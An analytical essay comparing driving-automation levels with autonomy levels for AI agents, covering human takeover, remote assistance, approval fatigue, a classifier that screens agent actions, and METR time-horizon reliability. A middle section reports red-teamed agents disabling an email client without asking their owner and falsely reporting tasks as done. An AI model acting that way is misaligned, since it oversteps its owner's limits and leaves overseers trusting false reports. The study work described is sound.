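Real products have already reached the top of the user-role scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, five of which work mainly through a web browser. Its website puts chat agents at Levels 1 to 3, browser agents at Levels 4 and 5, and business agents at Level 1 or 2 in design but Levels 3 to 5 when deployed. The researchers used public information and did not test the agents' behavior. They found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30, so at least one of the five browser agents reached the top two levels without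 a published evaluation. Its developer may still have tested it and kept the results private.

Morris and colleagues still listed fully autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" in a September 2025 revision of their paper. This is consistent with the index, because the index's Level 5 describes how little a user is involved, while theirs describes an agent good enough to justify that. Level numbers differ between other scales too. For example, Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to Level 2 on the user-role scale.

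### Levels that an agent has to earn

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical tests for its levels. Among other things, a Level 1 agent must work with at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions shift slightly. A Level 2 system must keep improving itself in at least one area for seven days in a row. Letting an agent act without asking the user to confirm wouldn't help it pass either test.

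The pass marks still don't show when supervision can end. A system can reach a higher level with a lower score, since Level 0 requires an autonomy score of 0.95 on scripted workflows, while Level 1 requires only 0.5 on a wider set of tasks. Few people would let a system that fails 40% of the time use a bank account unsupervised.

*Data Agents* (2026), which has six levels for agents that manage and analyze data, requires reliability but gives no figure for it. Its Level 4 agents must be reliable enough not to need human supervision. That is much harder to achieve than removing the supervision, which any developer can do. The user-role paper also proposes a test that would assign levels by how little help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, so an agent's level would also depend on its performance.

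### Whether a design decision can hide difficulty

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls autonomy "a deliberate design decision". This gives defenders of such schemes a good answer to the critics. If the levels describe design choices, they are not a forecast that agents will move up them over time, so they can't hide how hard the final levels are to reach.

The answer is correct about this scheme. The paper says that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent" and that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It says Level 5 might be justified where users would make the results worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world. It also proposes that a government agency or another independent body could test agents and issue certificates. Each certificate would set the highest level at which the agent may operate. *TrustX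 Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* similarly uses the same levels to apply stricter controls to agents at higher levels. Neither use involves extrapolating from the lower levels to the upper ones.

But sending out a car with nobody in the driver's seat is a design decision too. A company could have removed the safety drivers from its prototypes on the first day of testing. The hard part was making the cars good enough to do this responsibly. An agent's developer can't work out when to take the last step from its level number or from the fact that it is a choice. The scheme leaves out the difficulty of that step, but this doesn't imply that the step will be easy.

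People who know the driving levels may also assume that a Level 5 agent has been found fit to work alone, when its developer may only have switched off the approvals. The worry with cars is that readers will think the top levels are nearer than they are, but some agents have already reached the top levels, and readers may trust them too much because of that. This is a guess about readers that would need a survey to confirm.

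### Agent levels as roadmaps

The defense fails when people use levels to chart progress, as OpenAI did in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), drawing on a document that Bloomberg had reproduced, reports that the company defined five levels of AGI: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, "innovators" that aid invention and finally AI that does the work of an organization. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the company shared the levels with employees at an all-hands meeting. Goldman warns readers who might take the levels to imply "a slow, steady progression up the capability staircase" that OpenAI could just as well skip a level or two.

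OpenAI's five levels don't mention supervision. A system that takes actions belongs at Level 3 whether or not a person approves each action, and a Level 5 AI, which can do the work of an organization, could still report to a human board. The scale therefore doesn't show where a late jump in difficulty would come.

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) views J3016 much more favorably than its critics do, crediting it with grounding public discussion and guiding engineering roadmaps. It proposes six levels for data agents, and its overview spends about a sentence on each of the "evolutionary leaps" between them. At Level 2 an agent can observe its data systems and respond to feedback, at Level 3 it can plan the work, and the leap to Level 4 "eliminates supervision". The overview singles out the leap to Level 3 as critical and doesn't suggest that the leap to Level 4 might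 be much harder. Critics of the driving levels object to a very similar omission.

Level 4 in their scheme also combines two changes, since the agent loses its supervisor and starts finding its own problems. An agent that reliably did only its assigned work without supervision would have no clear place on the scale, though many companies might want one.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses a shorter scale for medical agents, with three levels. Clinicians confirm or review what the agent produces at the first two. According to the survey, no current system fully achieves Level 3, but some, such as radiology systems that check the quality of their own work, are "significant steps in this direction". The levels don't show how close such a system is to Level 3.

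OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Agents still often needed help, and in the preceding six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. The researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision, so meeting that date would not show that supervision had become unnecessary.

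## What the human supervisor does and what replaces that work

A human supervisor has at least four jobs: noticing when the system makes an error, noticing when conditions have moved outside its operating domain, taking over in time, and bringing the vehicle or task to a safe state. A system can take on some of these jobs and leave the rest to a person, so developers can remove the supervisor in stages.

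### Which jobs pass to the car

J3016 uses the word "supervise" only for Levels 1 and 2. SAE International gives the example of a driver who brakes after seeing that adaptive cruise control isn't keeping its distance in a curve.

For Levels 3 to 5, section 8.5 of the standard separates ordinary driving from the fallback and from reaching a minimal risk condition (a safe stop). A Level 3 system does the ordinary driving and checks whether it is about to leave its domain. For example, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines can cross a short stretch of faded paint by following the car ahead. If the lines stay hidden longer, it alerts the person to take over. That person decides whether to keep driving or to stop. At Level 4, the system also handles the fallback and the safe stop.

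| Job | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a driving error | Driver | System | System |
| Noticing a fault in the vehicle | Driver | System, or the person if the fault is obvious | System |
| Noticing the edge of the operating domain | Driver | System | System |
| Taking over | Driver, immediately | Person, after a request or an obvious fault | System |
| Reaching a safe state | Driver | Person | System |

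From Level 3 up, the system checks its own driving (top row), so it may not notice its own mistakes. If it misses a stopped truck, it doesn't request help, because its data show a clear lane. Without an independent check, such as a second type of sensor, nothing replaces the driver in catching that error, so the system has to make such errors much less often. The next section calculates how much less often.

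The bottom rows require new equipment as well as better driving. If a brake sticks on a Level 2 car, the driver feels the car pull left and corrects it. A Level 4 system has to detect the pull, correct it and bring the car to a safe stop. It also has to keep working after a failure, which is why SAE International's examples include a backup computer and a backup power source. If the backup power fails too, the car may stop where it is. J3016 calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and doesn't count it as reaching a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 car may do the same if the person ignores its request to take over, stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on.

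### How quickly people take over

Level 3 works only if people can take over in the time the car gives them. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car, often reading or playing a game, until an alert sounds or an obstacle appears. The researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

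The average time to take over driving was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 240 feet. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and probably took almost 20 seconds because they didn't need to hurry. In experiments that compared a long warning with a short one, people took 1.35 seconds longer with the long one.

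People responded 1.33 seconds later when holding a device such as a phone and 1.19 seconds later when their eyes were closed, although few experiments tested closed eyes. Zhang and colleagues also describe two earlier reviews of how much warning people need. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds seemed adequate. J3016 requires a Level 3 system to give several seconds of warning, which could be less than either figure.

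These averages probably make the takeover look safer than it is. Individual times varied more where the average was slower, and collisions come from the outliers, as Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the analysis, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). They also note that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as fast. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car.

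Practice also helps drivers take over faster. Volunteers took over about one second faster the second time than the first. As the system improves, drivers take over less often and get less practice. The owner of a good Level 3 car might go months between takeover requests, so nearly every real takeover would resemble a first attempt.

### What automation does to the person watching

A Level 2 driver, by contrast, may get no alert at all. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared two or more degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether people's performance rose or fell as automation increased. A score of +1 means performance always rose with automation, and -1 means it always fell.

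More automation improved performance while the automation worked, with an average score of +0.51 across 16 experiments. It worsened performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, with a score of -0.34 across nine experiments. People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (-0.29). Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, however, only five found a drop, while four found no effect and two found an improvement.

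Onnasch and colleagues also looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. The scores were more extreme, at +0.68 for routine work and -0.90 after a failure. The second figure seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, so its exact size means little. But if there is a real boundary between analyzing and choosing, both kinds of level scheme cross it early. A car does so when it starts to steer or brake for the driver, and an AI agent does so when it starts choosing which commands to run instead of only suggesting them. The supervisor would then become less reliable well before anyone proposed removing the supervisor.

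These results may not generalize well, because most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks, and the method counts whether an effect was statistically significant but ignores its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. The evidence from driving is also less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, with only some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road.

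### Why Google dropped its highway product

Google's self-driving car project planned to sell a feature that would drive on highways and alert the driver when it needed help. John Krafcik, who later ran the project as Waymo, said the company had seen this as a quick way to get to market. In 2013 the company filmed employees trying the technology. The videos showed them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones while the cars travelled at up to 56 miles an hour, according to AM Online's *Google admits drivers fell asleep in tests of self-driving cars* (2017).

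CleanTechnica reports that Krafcik called the findings "pretty scary" and said it was hard for the testers to take over because "they have lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that would never need a person to intervene. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes the abandoned features as requiring drivers to take control in dangerous situations. Because the driver could wait for an alert, the product was closer to Level 3 than to Level 2.

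This evidence is anecdotal. The news reports don't give the number of testers who misbehaved, and Waymo first showed the videos in 2017, when it had an interest in explaining why its cars should have no driver. Still, the testers were Google employees, and we might expect employees to take more care with an unfinished product than ordinary customers would.

The episode also shows that a company can decide to remove the human before its machine is ready. Google gave up on the human fallback because people were bad at it, even though its cars could not yet do that job. It then had to build something to do every job in the table above before it could sell anything.

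### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but remote workers still assist them. When a car can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to a remote worker, often as a multiple-choice question. The worker may tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle. The car's software can accept or reject the advice, according to the company's statements in The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*.

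Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote helpers respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. As of February 17, 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ratio may have changed since then, because the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026).

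These numbers put an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the workers were never idle, they had less than two minutes per ride. That is too little time to supervise each car the way a safety driver would. But it is enough for ten answers of ten seconds each, so the staffing figures don't show that the cars rarely need help.

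*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters to seven US companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. It argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. An earlier letter from the same office cites a former Waymo worker who reportedly had to step in about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The letter calls the discrepancy unexplained. The two figures may count different events, since a disengagement is a human taking over a test car rather than a car asking for advice.

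Others think the criticism is exaggerated. The Autopian notes that Waymo publicly described its remote workers in May 2024, and argues that people should want a car to request human help when it can't tell what to do. Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat* quotes the newsletter Understanding AI, which called 70 a "surprisingly small number" for so many vehicles.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "driverless". In J3016, a vehicle is in driverless operation if nobody on board is its driver or its fallback. This definition allows a remote worker to give advice, and it even covers a Level 3 vehicle with an empty driver's seat whose human fallback sits in an office and takes over by wireless link. Waymo's cars are therefore driverless in the standard's sense, but the public may wrongly assume that the word rules out remote human help.

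A better test is whether the car can still reach a safe stop if no remote worker answers, as Level 4 requires. If it can't, the remote worker is its fallback. Companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, when they can't reach a remote worker in time. The office replies that this assumes the car can pull over without guidance. That objection is fair, because the companies described a design in their letters but gave no test results for it.

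Remote workers can also introduce errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but in this case it didn't.

Some companies also let remote staff move the cars. Tesla told Markey's office that its workers can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo says some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo says this has never happened outside training. J3016 doesn't count remote driving as driving automation.

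People also still decide where the cars may go. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving in November 2026. The software can detect when a car is about to leave its operating domain, but people set the boundary of that domain and can change it overnight.

### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. The user's job is easier than a driver's in one way, because the agent stops and waits for an answer. But the requests come so often that people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and reports that users accept 93% of the prompts.

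A 93% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfectly attentive user would approve exactly that share if 93% of the proposed actions were harmless. To measure fatigue, a researcher could mix known bad actions with ordinary ones and compare how many of the bad ones users refuse early and late in a session. Anthropic gives no such figure. Its account does suggest that approvers get too many requests, the opposite of the problem for Level 3 drivers, who are asked to take over so rarely that they get no practice.

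Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a classifier to approve actions. The classifier is a second AI model that allows or blocks each action, except low-risk ones such as reading files, which skip the check. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step then reasons about them.

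Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

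The test can't show whether the classifier is better or worse than a person. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so any bad action that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement on running with no approvals but arguably worse than careful manual review. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might do better.

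Auto mode also has a fallback. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in, much as a Level 3 car asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. If the agent is running where no user can be asked, the system ends the process. This resembles a Level 4 car stopping by itself, except that the agent may not have reached a safe place to stop.

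### Agents that ask at the wrong times

A remote worker can help a Waymo car only if the car recognizes that it needs help. The same is true of any agent that is supposed to work alone and call a person when necessary. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in such an arrangement. They gave the agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted use of a computer's command line. For two weeks, 20 researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

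The paper places its agents at Level 2 on the scale from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*. Reuth Mirsky, who created the scale, is also a co-author of the paper. A Level 2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks by itself. A Level 3 agent also has to recognize when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person, rather than just get stuck and wait. The agents in the study could send email, run commands and manage files, but they didn't reliably recognize when they should defer to their owners.

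One agent was trying to keep information confidential but had no tool for deleting email. Instead of asking its owner for help, it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. False reports are especially bad for supervision because they lead the person to believe there is nothing to check.

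The agents often asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to work independently, and they sometimes passed suspicious emails on to a person. But an agent that asks ten unnecessary questions and then does something destructive without asking has used up its owner's attention and still failed to hand over control when it should have. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it recognizes its limits.

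The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, because the researchers were trying to break the agents and needed only one success for a case study. The Level 2 rating is the paper's judgment, not the result of a scored test. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, so newer models may behave differently.

### Where an agent can safely stop

A car's minimal risk condition is always some kind of stop. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, a Level 4 car may stop in its path, pull out of traffic or drive back to its depot. For an AI agent, whether stopping is safe depends on the task and how far along the agent is.

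Suppose an agent rewriting a program in a separate copy of the code stops after changing 12 of 30 files. The copy may no longer run, but customers are still using the old version. A programmer can finish the work or throw it away, losing only time. Anthropic relies on this kind of safety in auto mode, which lets an agent edit files inside its project without a classifier check, partly because users can review the edits afterward.

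Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer accounts from an old database to a new one while the shop is open, deleting each original as it goes. If it stops halfway, half of the customers are missing from whichever database the website uses. The shop would be safe with all of the accounts in either database, but getting there means finishing or reversing the move, and the agent doing that work has just failed. Ending the process, as auto mode does when no user is available, would prevent further mistakes but leave the shop broken. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted this kind of database migration on a live system.

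A designer can often make stopping safer. If the agent copies every account first and deletes the originals only after a check, the old database stays usable for most of the job. A simple separate program could restore a backup if the agent fails. The AAM/5C model proposes this kind of rollback for information systems. Like a Level 4 car's backup computer, the program has to keep working when the main system doesn't. It may not get built while a person is supervising, because that person can repair the damage.

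A rollback can't undo a sent email, so an agent that is about to send a confidential file to the wrong customer has to recognize that something is wrong before it sends the file. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably do this.

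## How much more reliable a system must be without a supervisor

Suppose a system makes errors at rate e, and its supervisor catches a share c of them in time. The rest do harm at rate e(1 − c). If the supervisor leaves and nothing else changes, every error does harm, so the rate rises to e. Removing the supervisor multiplies the rate of harm by 1/(1 − c).

As a hypothetical example, a car might make one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its driver might catch 99% of such errors. Harm would then occur once every 100,000 miles. Without the driver, it would occur once every 1,000 miles, so engineers would have to make errors 100 times rarer just to keep the car as safe as it was.

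| Share of errors the supervisor catches | Improvement needed to stand still |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

The more errors a supervisor catches, the more reliable the system must become to be as safe without one. A tired programmer who approves almost everything might catch only half of an agent's bad commands, so the agent would only need to halve its rate of bad commands to be as safe alone. But the agent wasn't very safe even with that supervision, so matching that level of safety may not be enough.

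The share c can also fall as errors become rarer, since people watch a reliable machine less closely. Suppose the car improves to one error every 10,000 miles, and its driver relaxes and now catches only 90% of errors. Harm still occurs once every 100,000 miles, even though the car makes a tenth as many errors. If the driver catches only 80%, harm occurs once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. The driver's inattention doesn't change the total improvement needed, from one error per 1,000 miles to one per 100,000, but it can keep the safety record flat, or make it worse, while the car improves.

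The formula leaves out accidents the supervisor causes. If the driver of the original car also causes one harmful accident every 200,000 miles by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment, the car needs to become only about 67 times better. The formula also assumes that nothing replaces the supervisor. An automatic check that catches a share m of the errors changes the factor to (1 − m)/(1 − c). If a careful reviewer missed 1% of an agent's bad actions and Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, as it did in the company's small test, replacing the reviewer with the classifier would multiply harm by 17, compared with 100 if nothing replaced the reviewer.

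### Counting the gap in nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. A supervisor who catches 99% of errors therefore adds two nines.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used this idea to explain why such work takes so long. He described a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work", as quoted in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, an online discussion of the interview. A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines during his roughly five years there, and said that more remained.

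If Karpathy is right, difficulty could jump late because the step to unsupervised operation contains more nines than the steps before it, even if the last improvements aren't unusually hard. Replacing a driver who catches 99% of errors would take twice as much work as building the 90% demo, or between three and five years at the pace Karpathy remembers. This supports the premise that difficulty rises sharply where supervision ends. But the arrival date of unsupervised operation would still be predictable if each nine took a known time.

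The evidence that each nine takes equal work is weak. Karpathy recalled the number of nines from memory and said he was unsure of it. There are also reasons to expect the work to increase with each nine. Engineers learn from failures, and a car that fails every 1,000 miles produces 100 of them in 100,000 miles, while one that fails every 100,000 miles takes 10 million miles to produce as many. The remaining failures probably also have more varied causes, so each fix prevents fewer of them.

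Some nines take little work, however. If two brake computers each fail once in 1,000 trips and their failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in a million, so the second computer adds three nines. Two cameras that the same low sun can blind don't give this gain, because their failures aren't independent. Equal work per nine is therefore a rough rule that could be wrong in either direction.

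The number of nines also depends on the unit. US roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human driving has almost eight nines of reliability per mile if only deaths count as failures. An agent with three nines per command may issue ten commands on one job and 10,000 on another, so its reliability per job can vary widely. These figures don't show that agents are "five nines behind cars", because a mile and a command aren't comparable units.

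### Proving that errors are rare enough

Before removing the supervisor, a developer also has to find out whether errors are rare enough. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is exp(−rm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the developer needs to drive, without a death, the distance at which this chance falls to 5%, which is −ln(0.05)/r, or roughly 3/r. For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from research at the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

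If there is one death along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers, rather than just as good, can take many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. It criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are very few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The website Driverless Future argues that researchers should count fatal crashes, which gives 291 million miles at 95% confidence. Accepting 50% confidence would reduce this to 67 million, which is still a lot of driving.

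*Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock behind these figures, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a company sells its cars. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months if each car drove 150 miles a day. But a company can collect those miles only after it has removed the safety drivers. Miles with a safety driver measure e(1 − c), the rate of fatal errors that the driver fails to catch. A car that is as safe as a human driver when its supervisor catches 99% of fatal errors could therefore have 100 times the human fatality rate without a supervisor.

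By the same formula, a developer needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 1,000. Computers can run these in parallel, and nobody is hurt if the agent fails in a test environment. But it is hard to find 3,000 different tasks that resemble the agent's real work and that someone can grade correctly. If graders wrongly mark one success in 200 as a failure, a perfect agent will appear to fail five times as often as the target allows.

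### How METR measures agents

The nonprofit METR introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success. If an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% horizon is two hours. The agent may finish much sooner, and the figure doesn't mean that it can safely work unsupervised for two hours.

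METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the agent six attempts at each task, which a program can score automatically, and fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those percentages.

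According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the other times. As agents began to complete nearly all the tasks, the estimates of their time horizons became very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

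*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If "finish" means METR's usual standard of a 50% success rate, the newest 50% horizon is around 40 hours.

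The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5, released in 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, made before a March correction that affected its measurements, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. An agent that can do a long day's work half the time may therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour. Even an 80% success rate is far below what most people would accept from an unsupervised agent with access to their bank account.

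METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and such tasks are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%, but that wouldn't show how far behind they are.

### From half the time to nearly always

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate the gap. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25%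 chance of completing a two-day task, because it must get through both days without failing.

If the 50% horizon is T, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T. Setting this equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives

t = T × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

At an 80% success rate, the horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. At 99% it is 1/69 as long, and at 99.9% it is 1/693 as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

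Measured time horizons at 80% reliability are shorter than the predicted third of the 50% horizon. The ratio was about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes against 59), between a fifth and a sixth for GPT-5, and about a fourteenth in METR's first figures for Opus 4.6. Ord considered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data, but later gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate.

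The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord describes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton used a curve called the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k. The agent's failure rate per minute is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, with values clustered around 0.6. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks but worse on short ones, where anyone would look for 99% success.

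For a given k, the fractions in the half-life model must be raised to the power 1/k. The table shows both versions, and how long an agent's horizon at each success rate would take to reach the current 50% horizon if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate: share of 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Months behind | Declining rate (k = 0.6): share of 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Months behind |
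|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 6 | 1/7 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 10 | 1/23 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 22 | 1/1,160 | 10.2 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 34 | 1/54,000 | 15.7 | 57 |

At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, the 22 months at 99% become 43. The choice of curve matters about as much. With the Weibull's k at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about two minutes. Ord reports that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and that the data can't show which curve is right. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

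Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people affects these dates less than the choice of failure model does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 moves the dates by about four months, while switching between the two failure models moves the 99% date by 15 months.

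Both models are consistent with Karpathy's claim that each nine takes about the same time, at least after the first. On a task of fixed length, another nine takes about 12 months if the failure rate is constant and 20 months if k is 0.6. Equal time doesn't mean equal work, though, because AI companies have been spending more every year. A later nine that took the same number of months would probably have cost more.

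Successive doublings of an AI model's time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, and critics make the same complaint about autonomy levels. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper adds that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the data.

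### The gap between tests and work

A larger problem is that agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts 95% success on a three-hour task, and the version with a declining failure rate predicts 86%. In October 2026, OpenAI's own agents completed without help only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In March, the figures were 23% and 13%.

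These results also suggest that the failure rate per hour declines as tasks get longer. With a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should fall to about 21%, but it fell only to 35%. A declining rate means that giving an agent shorter tasks raises its success rate slowly. Treating the ranges as three and six hours and extending a declining-rate curve through the two points gives an 80% horizon of only about ten minutes.

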